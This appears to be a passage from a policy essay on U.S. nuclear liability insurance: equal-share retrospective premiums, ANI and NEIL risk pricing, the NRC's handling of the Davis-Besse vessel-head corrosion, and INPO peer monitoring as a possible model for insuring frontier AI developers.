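The debate over whether Price-Anderson subsidizes nuclear power has mostly concerned the government and the public, not what some reactor owners pay for others. In 1985 Senator James McClure answered the subsidy charge by saying the government had never paid "1 dime" in public liability claims. Arceneaux and colleagues call the Act's cost to the public negligible, because the industry's own insurance has replaced the federal indemnity for large reactors.

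These statements describe what the government has paid so far, which is a poor measure of a subsidy for rare disasters. A neighbor's promise to pay for any fire is valuable to a homeowner even if the house has never burned down. The value of the liability limit depends on the chance of an accident whose damage exceeds it and on how much of that damage the industry would not have to pay for.

Economists who estimate the subsidy generally try to value this limit, usually for an average reactor. The well-known estimates don't measure the transfer between reactors separately, and a calculation for an average reactor can't, because the average reactor neither gains nor loses from equal shares.

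Either of the two amounts can also change without the other. Congress could abolish the liability limit and keep the transfer between reactors, or it could end the transfer by matching each reactor's share perfectly to its risk and keep the limit. The limit shifts costs from the industry to the public. Equal shares shift costs from riskier reactors to safer ones, which leaves the industry's total unchanged.

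The transfer from safer to riskier reactors might be fairly small. If the pool's expected costs are $237,000 a year per reactor, as assumed earlier, and half the reactors are twice as risky as the other half, risk-based charges would be about $158,000 a year for each safer reactor and $316,000 for each riskier one. Under equal shares, each safer reactor would overpay by about $79,000 a year, and the total transfer would be a little under $4 million a year. If the riskier reactors were ten times as risky as the safer ones, each safer reactor would overpay by about $194,000 a year.

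A better estimate would need the chance of a serious accident at each plant. Engineers have built risk models for individual plants, so someone could try to calculate that chance. But insurers told Arceneaux and colleagues that they couldn't assess nuclear risk actuarially.

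## The nuclear policies that do price risk: site liability and property insurance

Even without actuarial data, insurers charge some reactors more than others. ANI sets a separate premium for each site's primary layer, based partly on the reactor and partly on how well its owner runs it. The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves also varies its charges, including those members owe only after an accident.

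### How ANI rates a site

Arceneaux and colleagues, who took much of their account of nuclear insurance from ANI, list six characteristics that its underwriters review:

- the type of reactor, such as boiling water or pressurized water
- its use, for example power, testing or research
- its size, measured by thermal power
- its location, including the density of population and the value of property nearby
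- its containment, the structure that should hold radiation in after an accident
- its operating history, including releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events

Size and location usually vary most and affect the premium most. Other things being equal, a reactor costs more to insure if it is larger or has more people and more valuable property around it. The underwriters also consider earthquakes and weather. They compare each reactor's operating history with those of all the others ANI insures, then add a charge or give a credit. ANI thus considers the operator's performance in addition to size and location, the two factors that Congress let the NRC consider for the secondary layer until 1988.

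In 2019 the average single-reactor site paid $987,000 a year for $450 million of cover. By 2025 it paid about $1.1 million for $500 million, according to the NRC. The price stayed at about $2.20 for every $1,000 of cover.

Licensees also pay ANI two flat charges. One is for a policy that covers injury claims by nuclear workers against companies other than their own employers. The other pays for running the secondary layer and for ANI's promise to cover some unpaid retrospective premiums. The table shows what a typical site paid in 2019:

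| Yearly charge | One reactor | Two reactors | Three reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary layer (average) | $987,000 | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Worker policy | $67,000 | $134,000 | $201,000 |
| Secondary layer | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |

A second reactor adds only about half as much to the primary premium as the first, because both share one policy limit. But it doubles the flat charges and what the licensee would owe in retrospective premiums.

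### Pricing with almost no losses

Insurers still have few reactors and almost no record of large losses to learn from, much as in 1957, so ANI relies mainly on its underwriters' judgment.

Large accidents are too rare for a reactor's record to show how safe it is. Suppose 95 reactors run for 40 years without an accident that exceeds the primary layer. If each reactor's true chance of such an accident were 1 in 4,000 a year, the industry would have about a 39 percent chance of a record that clean. If the true chance were 1 in 40,000, the industry's chance would be 91 percent. Even the whole industry's record would therefore be weak evidence about which rate was right. For a single reactor, the chances of a clean record are 99.0 percent and 99.9 percent, so 40 years without an accident is almost no evidence of whether it is one of the safer ones.

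McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* describes how actuaries faced this problem in the early 1970s. The pools that then insured nuclear property had earned about $47 million in premiums since 1959 and incurred nearly $15 million in losses and related expenses. Many of their policies had limits of $100 million, so a single accident could cost more than twice what they had ever collected, even though the business looked very profitable. The insurers asked five actuaries for a plan that would make rates respond to losses while still accounting for such an accident.

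The actuaries called the first $5 million of any loss "normal" and the rest "excess." They assumed that half of all expected losses would be excess. Data on large fires suggested a lower share, but engineers and underwriters thought that contamination made a catastrophe more likely. Each year the plan multiplied every premium by:

(A + Z × B + (1 − Z) × E) / T

A and B are the industry's actual normal and excess losses, as fractions of premiums. E is the expected excess fraction, T is the expected total, and Z is the weight given to the actual record of excess losses. In McClure's example, A was 0.333, B was zero, E was 0.332 and T was 0.664. Z was only 0.10, so the premium fell by 4.9 percent. If the actuaries had given the record full weight by setting Z at 1, the premium would have fallen by about half.

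Every policy got the same percentage change, whatever the plant's own losses. McClure explains that a formula based on each plant's losses would either swing widely or hardly respond. This is a good argument against rating a plant by its accidents, but it doesn't rule out rating it by its size, its surroundings or how its owner runs it.

Insurers could also base premiums on engineering models. The NRC has 68 risk models covering all 94 reactors operating in 2021, and it uses them to judge how serious a safety problem is. Earlier studies of earthquakes, fires and other outside hazards produced estimates of core damage risk that varied by several orders of magnitude between plants. Some of this variation came from the plants' designs and locations, but some came from the analysts' methods and assumptions. If premiums followed these estimates exactly, owners would be charged partly for differences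 in analysis rather than in risk.

### Refunds that depend on the whole industry

ANI adjusts for its uncertainty afterward, through the Industry Credit Rating Plan. About 75 percent of each premium goes into a reserve that can be used only for claims and related expenses. The rest covers administration, engineering, taxes, commissions and profit. After ten years, ANI refunds part of the reserve to policyholders, depending on the whole industry's claims.

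The reserve is large compared with official estimates of risk. For the average one-reactor site in 2019, it received about $740,000, enough to cover a full $450 million loss every 608 years. The core damage risk given by Arceneaux and colleagues works out to about once every 19,000 years for an average reactor. The comparison is rough, because the premium also pays for smaller claims and lawyers, but it shows why ANI can afford to return so much.

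Refunds have varied widely. Policyholders eventually got back about $161,000 of every $1 million in premiums from 1989 and about $700,000 of every $1 million from 2008. The insurers have returned about 62 percent of the reserve premiums paid from 1957 to 2008. They keep the investment income, which provides around half of their earnings from nuclear risks.

The refund plan weakens the part of the premium that rewards good operation. Suppose ANI charges a badly run plant an extra $100,000 and the plan returns 70 percent of it, as it did for premiums from 2008. The owner gets $70,000 back after ten years. If money earns 4 percent a year, that refund is worth about $47,000 when the owner pays the premium, so the penalty is about $53,000. The plant's own claims barely affect its refund, because all policyholders share the cost. The secondary layer also spreads costs across plants, but the refund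 plan uses money that has already been collected.

### NEIL's premiums, penalties and calls

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, so the plant owners it insures are also its members. It covers damage, contamination and accidental outages, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*. ANI stopped selling property insurance directly to nuclear plants in the late 1990s, and NEIL now provides it.

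The NRC requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site so that the owner can stabilize and clean up the plant after an accident. Only NEIL provides this insurance. Some owners buy much more. The Nebraska Public Power District, for example, had $2.1 billion of cover in 2024, according to Blatchford's report to its board, *Review of Nuclear Property, Liability and Accidental Outage Insurance* (2024).

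NEIL's contracts show how it charges for risk. Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the NRC the main property policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. The policy provided $1.5 billion of cover for a premium of $4.785 million in the year from April 2014. NEIL works out premiums from its own rating manual, and its board approves any changes to the manual.

Inspections can raise a plant's premium. Some of NEIL's loss control standards are mandatory, and if a plant breaks one, NEIL can raise its premium or deductible, or suspend cover for the property or damage concerned. An increase normally takes effect 31 days after NEIL gives notice. The owner can ask for an exemption, but if NEIL refuses, the increase applies from the original date. If NEIL finds a dangerous condition, it can ask the owner to take the equipment out of service and, if the owner won't,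 suspend the relevant cover immediately.

Ratings by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety evaluator, can also affect the premium. If INPO puts a plant in category five, its lowest rating, the owner must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium. The clause applies only to category five, so it gives a plant in category four no reason to aim for category two. The policy also ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the owner's membership and the owner fails to tell NEIL within five business days.

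NEIL once had fewer ways to penalize a plant. Wilson (2002), in *Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the NRC the same plant's policy from October 2001, which cost $1.32 million for $500 million of cover. That policy had the same INPO clauses and let NEIL suspend cover if the owner ignored its safety requests, but it had no smaller penalties, such as a higher premium or deductible for breaking NEIL's standards. NEIL had added those by the 2014 policy. They are probably easier to use, since an insurer may hesitate to suspend a member's cover over a minor breach.

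Like the secondary layer, NEIL can demand more money from its members after an accident. Under the 2014 policy, it could call for up to ten times the annual premium, or $47.85 million from South Texas. It divides each call in proportion to what members already pay:

member's share = (its premium + its surcharges) / (all members' premiums + surcharges)

If NEIL called for twice the annual premium, South Texas would owe $9.57 million. If NEIL had already raised the premium by 10 percent because the plant broke NEIL's standards, the plant would owe about $10.5 million. A member that neglects its own plant can therefore pay more toward an accident at someone else's. But the surcharge would not raise the $47.85 million maximum, so it would make no difference in the largest calls.

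Members must pay a call within 20 business days, rather than over seven years as in the secondary layer. If a member defaults, NEIL can ask the others for more, up to their own maximums, whereas licensees in the secondary layer never cover one another's defaults. NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, according to AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers. NEIL had never made a call when AM Best reviewed it, so these rules were untested at the time.

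NEIL's shares show that a charge owed only after an accident can still depend on risk. They don't measure risk alone, because an owner that buys more cover presumably pays a larger premium.

### Why some charges vary and others don't

One possible explanation is that insurers price risk when they bear the losses, and they bear few of the losses in the secondary layer. In 2019 ANI's member companies kept 66 percent of the risk on each primary policy, NEIL took 27.1 percent, and other reinsurers took the rest. The members would have paid $297 million of a full $450 million loss, which gave them a strong reason to charge a large reactor near a city more than a small one in a rural area.

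The worker policy doesn't fit this explanation. ANI's members and reinsurers cover its claims, up to a limit of $450 million for the whole industry, but every reactor pays the same. ANI says this is because it can't identify anything that clearly distinguishes workers' claims at one site from those at another. The difficulty of measuring risk seems to explain this policy's equal charges better.

NEIL is harder to explain if only outside investors insist on pricing risk. Its members cover one another's losses, much as licensees do in the secondary layer, yet they have agreed to pay different premiums from one another and to face penalties for breaking the rules. They also own the insurer that sets their premiums, so they can change a rate they think is unfair. Licensees have no such control over the retrospective premium, which Congress and the NRC set.

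The difficulty of measuring risk can't be the whole reason for equal shares in the secondary layer, because ANI already rates the same reactors for the first $500 million of the same accidents. ANI might reply that most of the claims it handles are much smaller, so its ratings may not suit a disaster. But the factors that move its premiums most are size, population and property values, which should matter even more in a large accident.

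The measurement argument is stronger in a more modest form, which is that underwriters can defend a rough judgment when little money depends on it. A 20 percent surcharge on the average primary premium at a one-reactor site in 2019 would have cost about $197,000 a year, and the owner could have expected much of it back. The same surcharge on the maximum retrospective premium would cost $31.6 million for one accident. An owner would have good reason to challenge it in court, and a federal agency might struggle to defend it as "underwriting judgment."

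ANI's $30,000 annual charge for the secondary layer suggests that prices can also be flat because little money is at stake. The master policy in the eCFR lets the insurers set this premium themselves. Their main risk is that a licensee won't pay, which depends more on its finances than on its reactor. ANI could presumably charge financially weak companies more, but the charge raised only about $3 million in total in 2019, so setting separate prices might not be worth the trouble.

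These cases suggest that a charge varies with risk when whoever sets it bears the losses and can distinguish riskier plants from safer ones, and when enough money is at stake to justify the effort. The retrospective premium easily involves enough money, and the plants' risks can be distinguished at least roughly. But the NRC, which administers the charge, does not bear the losses, except when operators default.

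### Whether the differences are large enough to change behavior

Most of the variation in ANI's premiums can't encourage owners to make existing plants safer. An owner can't move a reactor away from a city and is unlikely to make it smaller to save on insurance. A reactor's type and containment are largely settled when the plant is built. Only operating history depends on how the owner runs the plant from year to year.

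A 10 percent surcharge for a poor record, applied to the average one-reactor premium of 2019, would cost the owner about $99,000 a year before any refund. On the assumptions used earlier, the full reward for halving an average reactor's risk to the secondary layer would be $118,000 a year. A modest adjustment by ANI could therefore replace much of the incentive that equal shares remove. But both sums are tiny compared with a nuclear plant's revenue. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $30 a megawatt-hour earns $720,000 a day, so one day's shutdown would cost more than seven years of the surcharge.

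NEIL charges more, but the conclusion is similar. A 10 percent increase would have cost South Texas $479,000 in 2014, spread over two reactors. An owner might make a cheap repair to avoid paying that every year, but probably wouldn't replace a major system.

The threat of losing cover gives NEIL's inspectors much more influence than any plausible surcharge could. If NEIL suspended cover for a dangerous piece of equipment and that equipment then wrecked the plant, the owner could lose up to $1.5 billion in insurance. NEIL can also cancel a policy on 60 days' notice with its board's approval, and the owner would have nowhere else to buy the property insurance that the NRC requires. The policies don't show how often inspectors use this influence.

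That influence mainly protects the plant, though it also protects the public when it prevents fires and equipment failures that can lead to a release of radiation. But NEIL has little financial reason to press for measures that would reduce only off-site harm, such as better evacuation plans, because the liability layers would cover most of the claims those measures prevent.

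## Davis-Besse and what federal oversight charges a badly run plant

At Davis-Besse, a one-reactor plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, acid ate almost all the way through the reactor's lid while the NRC was giving the plant good ratings. The case is a hard test for defenders of equal shares, who can argue that a risk-based premium is unnecessary because the NRC is responsible for protecting people off site and, unlike an insurer, can order a reactor to shut down.

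### The hole and the warnings

In March 2002, during a shutdown for refueling and inspection, the plant's owner found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, the 80-ton steel cap bolted to the top of the vessel that holds the fuel. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) attributes the hole to boric acid in the cooling water, which helps control the nuclear reaction in this type of reactor but can corrode ordinary steel. The acid had leaked from cracked tubes that pass through the head and had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge because it was never meant to hold the pressure.

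If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months without the head failing. Because there was no accident, the owner, FirstEnergy, owed nothing under the secondary layer.

The NRC's inspectors had seen several signs of the leak. Until mid-1998 the reactor lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of water a minute through unidentified leaks. The rate then rose as high as 0.8 gallons. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate was still 0.15 to 0.25 gallons afterward. The NRC did not pursue it further because the rate was below its limit of 1 gallon.

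Acid was also building up on the air coolers in the reactor building. Workers had seldom needed to clean the coolers before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times and collected rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the head itself in 2000. The inspector said he didn't remember seeing them and wouldn't have thought them significant at the time.

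GAO found that the inspectors didn't know what these signs meant and that the regional office was understaffed. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004) noted that NRC management had acknowledged "an institutional failure."

### The shutdown order that the NRC didn't issue

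In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in another plant's tubes, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refueling shutdown at the end of March. By November, operators had found cracking in all six other reactors from the same manufacturer, and the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down.

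FirstEnergy then offered to shut the reactor down on February 16 and take some precautions until then, such as running it slightly cooler. At a staff meeting, three people still voted for the order. The staff then voted only on whether a serious accident was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed it wasn't, and the NRC dropped the order.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was due in large part to a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inquiry also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of a hazard before closing a plant, although the law required only a lack of "reasonable assurance" that it was safe. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected both findings on behalf of the commissioners. He wrote that the staff had put safety first and correctly predicted the extent of the cracks,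 and that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion.

Meserve was right about the cracks. But the NRC's staff had relied partly on false information from FirstEnergy about its past inspections. GAO also found that the agency's estimate of the risk was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that a telephone call from the NRC would have been enough to close the plant.

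### What FirstEnergy paid

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, until the NRC approved its restart in March 2004. The costs that GAO and the government agencies reported come to about $674 million:

| Cost to FirstEnergy | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity bought to replace the plant's output | $348 million |
| Operations, maintenance and capital projects, including a new vessel head | $293 million |
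| NRC fine | $5.45 million |
| Settlement with the Justice Department | $28 million |

Some of this spending would have happened anyway, because a routine refueling shutdown cost the plant about $60 million. Even so, the fines made up only about 5 percent of the total.

The NRC's $5.45 million fine was the largest in its history, but the law allowed a much larger one. The agency calculated in its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) that the maximum for the main violation alone, running the reactor with a leak in a part where no leak is allowed, was about $75 million. It charged $5 million for that violation, partly because the long shutdown had already cost FirstEnergy so much. The other $450,000 was for deliberate violations, including giving the NRC false information and failing to clean and inspect the whole head.

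The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecuting the company in return for more than $23 million in fines and about $4.3 million of community projects. According to the department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the financial penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspections. Replacement power cost about $548,000 a day during the plant's refueling shutdown in 2000, so by a rough calculation, running for 47 days after December 31 was worth a similar amount, about $26 million.

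A penalty equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because companies don't always get caught. If an operator expects to gain $26 million from a false report and has a 50 percent chance of paying a $28 million penalty, it still gains $12 million on average. The $641 million cost of the shutdown was a penalty for years of poor maintenance. It doesn't change this calculation much, because FirstEnergy would have had to replace the reactor head whether it found the hole in December or February.

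FirstEnergy could not legally recover either fine from its electricity customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The inspector general noted that power producers could once pass most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to customers, but that deregulation had moved more of it to shareholders. Where customers still pay for shutdowns, owners have less reason to prevent the problems that cause them.

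### How the NRC grades a reactor

The NRC has used its current system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since April 2000. It covers seven areas: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping safety systems ready, maintaining the barriers that hold radiation in, preparing for emergencies, protecting workers from radiation, protecting the public from radiation, and keeping the plant secure (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*).

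Operators report performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly and how much coolant leaks. NRC inspectors look for failings and first decide whether each one is more than minor. If it is, they grade it green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. When a failing makes damage to the core more likely, the grade depends on how much it adds to the yearly chance:

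| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC then uses a chart called the action matrix to decide how to respond. If all of a reactor's results are green, it gets only the baseline inspections that every plant receives. One or two white results usually lead to an extra inspection of the causes. A yellow result, or several white ones in related areas, leads to a broader inspection and attention from more senior officials. After a red result or repeated serious problems, a large team examines how the whole plant is run. Plants in the chart's last column have unacceptable performance, and the NRC doesn't allow them to operate.

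By 2004 the NRC had formally ordered only one operating plant to shut down: Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep there. More often an operator agrees to keep a plant shut until the NRC is satisfied, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

Davis-Besse had only green results from the start of the system until the hole was found. The NRC settled on a red grade in May 2003, more than a year after the reactor shut down. The agency continued extra inspections until 2009, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

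The grades are rough estimates of risk, so an insurer could turn them into premiums. If every core-damage accident cost the secondary layer $4.5 billion, as assumed earlier, a white failing that lasted a year would add between $4,500 and $45,000 to the pool's expected costs, a yellow one between $45,000 and $450,000, and a red one at least $450,000. Davis-Besse would have paid no surcharge while its vessel head was corroding.

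### Flat fees and hourly charges

The nuclear industry pays for most of this oversight. In fiscal year 2004, fees covered about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget. Each operating reactor pays the same annual fee, regardless of its size or how well it is run. In fiscal year 2025, the fee was a little over $5 million, about 20 times the average reactor's expected yearly charge under the secondary layer, on the assumptions used earlier.

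The NRC charges separately for inspections and other work on a particular plant, at a little over $300 an hour. These charges rise when a plant performs badly. At $300 an hour, 200 extra hours of inspection would cost $60,000, and 2,000 extra hours would cost $600,000. The owner would also pay its own staff to prepare for the inspectors and fix what they found. But at the power price assumed earlier, a reactor the size of Davis-Besse earns about $635,000 a day, so the fees for even 2,000 extra hours are less than the revenue lost in a one-day shutdown.

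### Whether regulation can replace a price

In its 1975 report in the White House file, the congressional committee praised licensing and inspection as "loss prevention," which suggests a defense of equal charges. An insurer charges more for a dangerous reactor and hopes the owner will fix it, but a regulator that knows about the danger can order the owner to fix it.

A strict minimum standard also limits how much the owners of safe reactors can overpay under equal shares. If the NRC kept every reactor's yearly chance of a $4.5 billion accident below 1 in 10,000, each reactor's risk-based charge would be less than $450,000 a year, so no owner could overpay by more than that per reactor. Regulation can also reduce harm above the liability limit, which risk-based shares cannot do.

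One weakness of this defense is that a minimum standard doesn't reward owners for exceeding it. The 90 reactors in the NRC's top category for 2025 can't all be equally safe. If an owner in that group halves its reactor's risk, it still pays the same annual fee and gets the same baseline inspections. Under risk-based shares, the owner would save money, but only about $118,000 a year for an average reactor.

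Davis-Besse shows a more serious weakness, which is that a standard can't limit risks the regulator doesn't notice. Suppose the corrosion raised the chance of a $4.5 billion accident to 1 in 200 a year for four years. The reactor would have added about $90 million to the pool's expected costs, but in a pool of 95 reactors, its own share of that would have been less than $1 million.

A risk-based premium would probably not have reflected the problem either. ANI's credits for good performance depend partly on a plant's regulatory record, and Davis-Besse's record was good. FirstEnergy would also have had a reason to mislead an insurer that charged more for corrosion, just as it misled the NRC.

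Supporters of the present system can reply that lost output costs a bad operator far more than any plausible surcharge would. On the assumptions used earlier, a reactor ten times as dangerous as the average would owe about $2.4 million a year under risk-based shares. FirstEnergy spent $641 million during the shutdown, which equals about 270 years of those payments.

But a shutdown costs money whether it is for repairs or for an inspection. The threat of losing output normally encourages owners to maintain their equipment, since a breakdown can stop a reactor. At Davis-Besse, it also gave FirstEnergy a reason to put off inspecting the vessel head. When the company asked the NRC for a delay, it told the agency how much a separate shutdown would cost.

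The NRC's staff struggled to explain why the reactor would be safe to run on December 31 but not a few days later. An insurer could have avoided choosing a date by charging for each day without an inspection, but the charge would have been too small to matter. If the chance of a $4.5 billion accident was 1 in 200 a year, a full risk-based premium for the 47 days would have been about $2.9 million, compared with the $26 million FirstEnergy stood to gain. Even an insurer that knew about the corrosion would have needed the power to close the plant or suspend its cover.

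Regulation can therefore replace risk-based premiums better than the NRC's failure at Davis-Besse might suggest, but only when inspectors find the hazard and their managers act on it. When they don't, the pool puts almost no financial pressure on the plant, because every reactor pays an equal share.

### Fewer inspections since 2025

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. In 2024 Congress told it to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 the president told it by executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. The first changes, in 2025, let inspectors check the minimum number of items in each procedure instead of the usual number. Cybersecurity inspections moved from every two years to every three.

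The commissioners approved much larger changes on March 25, 2026 (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Together with the 2025 changes and cuts to security inspections, they reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. King puts the previous total at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. A 38 percent cut would remove about 765 of those hours and save the owner about $230,000 a year in hourly charges. Well-run and badly run plants both get the reduction, because it applies to the baseline inspections.

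Security inspections are falling by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). By 2028, plant operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own security while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC has evidence that reactors have become safer. King reports that the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent as in the system's first five years, despite a slight recent increase. The average yearly number of white, yellow and red results has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before, although part of that drop comes from changes in how the NRC grades security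 problems. The NRC is keeping two resident inspectors at every plant.

The fall in emergency shutdowns is good evidence of better operation, because a shutdown is hard to hide or misjudge. Inspection results are weaker evidence, since fewer findings could mean that plants have fewer problems or that inspectors are noticing fewer. A hazard like the one at Davis-Besse might not show up in any of these figures, since the indicators there were all green.

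Two of the changes affect the parts of the system that failed there. The first is to the test for whether a problem is more than minor. In June 2026 the NRC added numerical thresholds and screening questions, which can let lower-risk issues be screened out sooner, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Operators must still correct any violation that inspectors find, but the NRC will record fewer of the least serious ones. At least one NRC staff member formally objected to the screening proposal.

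GAO described what happened at Davis-Besse after an earlier change of this kind. Before 2000, several inspection reports on the plant mentioned leaks, acid or rust. The system introduced that year limited reports to problems of more than minor significance, and the signs disappeared from the reports while the corrosion continued. Each sign looked minor by itself, so a more consistent test might have screened them out too.

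The second change affects inspections of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners told the staff to keep a team inspection for this, but it will have two inspectors instead of four and cover one area instead of four, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. Failure to fix known problems was central to the Davis-Besse case. FirstEnergy's staff had closed at least three reports of acid on the vessel head without finding the acid's source.

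Nobody yet knows whether the cuts will let such a hazard last longer. If they do, a reactor with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a $4.5 billion accident would add $22.5 million to the pool's expected costs for each extra year the hazard went unnoticed. That is as much as the cuts would save nearly 100 two-reactor sites combined in a year. An owner with no other reactors would bear about 1 percent of the added cost. ANI would also find it harder to make up for weaker oversight, because its ratings draw on the NRC's findings.

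## Three Mile Island, INPO and whether shared bills make operators watch one another

Other operators might also act as a check on a badly run plant, since they would share the bill for its accidents. Some writers on AI insurance think such arrangements made American nuclear plants safer. They point to INPO, which the industry founded after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### The 1979 accident and its bill

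On March 28, 1979, human error, faulty equipment and poor design together led to a partial meltdown of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island. Arceneaux and colleagues report that it had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. Insurers paid $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to expenses such as litigation. The primary layer was then $160 million, so the accident used less than half of it and the secondary layer paid nothing.

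Even without a primary layer, the 70 reactors then operating could have covered the whole $71 million for about $1 million each. The owner's losses were much larger. According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), General Public Utilities, the plant's parent company, arranged $412 million of credit in June 1979 to buy replacement electricity. State regulators would not let it earn a return on the undamaged Unit 1 until that reactor restarted in October 1985. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) explains that the NRC began requiring property insurance because the accident had shown that cleaning up a plant could matter far more than claims from the public.

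### The case for peer monitoring

Peer monitoring means that members of a pool watch one another and press for safety because they share the losses. In an essay on insurance for frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), Reddy argues that retrospective premiums gave every nuclear operator a stake in the others' safety. On this account, INPO emerged partly because operators realized that another company's negligence could cost them money.

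*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes mandatory insurance for AI developers, attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation and "shared liability in the form of fragile public trust." Trout thus emphasizes the operators' shared reputation, while Reddy argues that they also shared a debt. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because a legislature can create a shared debt much more easily than a shared reputation.

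The basic logic of Reddy's version is sound. Under equal shares, a repair that makes a reactor safer lowers a company's expected pool charge by the same amount whether the reactor is its own or another company's on the other side of the country.

But the gain to any one company is small. If an average reactor's risk were halved, the pool would save $118,000 a year, of which a one-reactor company would keep only $1,250 and Constellation $26,000. If the necessary inspections cost $50,000 a year, the owners as a group would be $68,000 better off, but no company would gain by paying for them alone. Each would rather let someone else pay, which economists call free-riding.

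Let c be the yearly cost of monitoring a plant, d the resulting fall in its yearly chance of an accident, and L the accident's cost to the pool. A company with k of the N reactors would pay for the monitoring by itself only if:

c < (k / N) × d × L

The owners as a group would gain whenever c is less than d × L. A common body can solve the problem by dividing the cost in the same way as the benefit, so that each owner pays c / N and saves d × L / N per reactor. Every owner then gains whenever the group does.

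INPO is funded in much the same way, with each company contributing based on the number of reactors it owns, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. A company could still try to save money by leaving INPO, though no company that runs a commercial reactor ever has. A company that left might lose its property insurance, because NEIL expects its members to belong to INPO.

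### How INPO watches its members

The utilities had incorporated INPO by October 1979, when a presidential commission on the accident called on the industry to set and police its own standards, though most accounts date INPO's founding to December. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. INPO monitors operators mainly by inspecting their plants. It also trains nuclear workers and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses.

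The best-known account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who drew on more than 100 interviews. INPO did not give him its internal documents, so he got them from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which, as a federal agency, has to release records on request.

James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the Deepwater Horizon commission that INPO had carried out nearly 1,200 evaluations since 1980, visiting each plant about once every two years. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) reprints his testimony. A typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two writing and reviewing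 its findings.

Borrowing staff also reduces free-riding, because the employees a company lends can bring back good ideas from the plants they visit. By 2010, more than 13,000 industry employees had served on INPO's teams.

At first INPO sent its reports to every member. Rees read dozens of them and found the language restrained, because chief executives were nervous about what a blunt report might do to their companies. In the mid-1980s, after a review led by the former utility chairman Lee Sillin, INPO toughened its language and began rating each plant numerically. It also started sending each full report only to the plant's owner.

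The chief executives still learn one another's ratings at an annual conference, where INPO's president shows them every site's rating, from 1 (the best) to 5, in a private meeting. Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites got a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive called the system "management by embarrassment" (quoted by Rees, cited in Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

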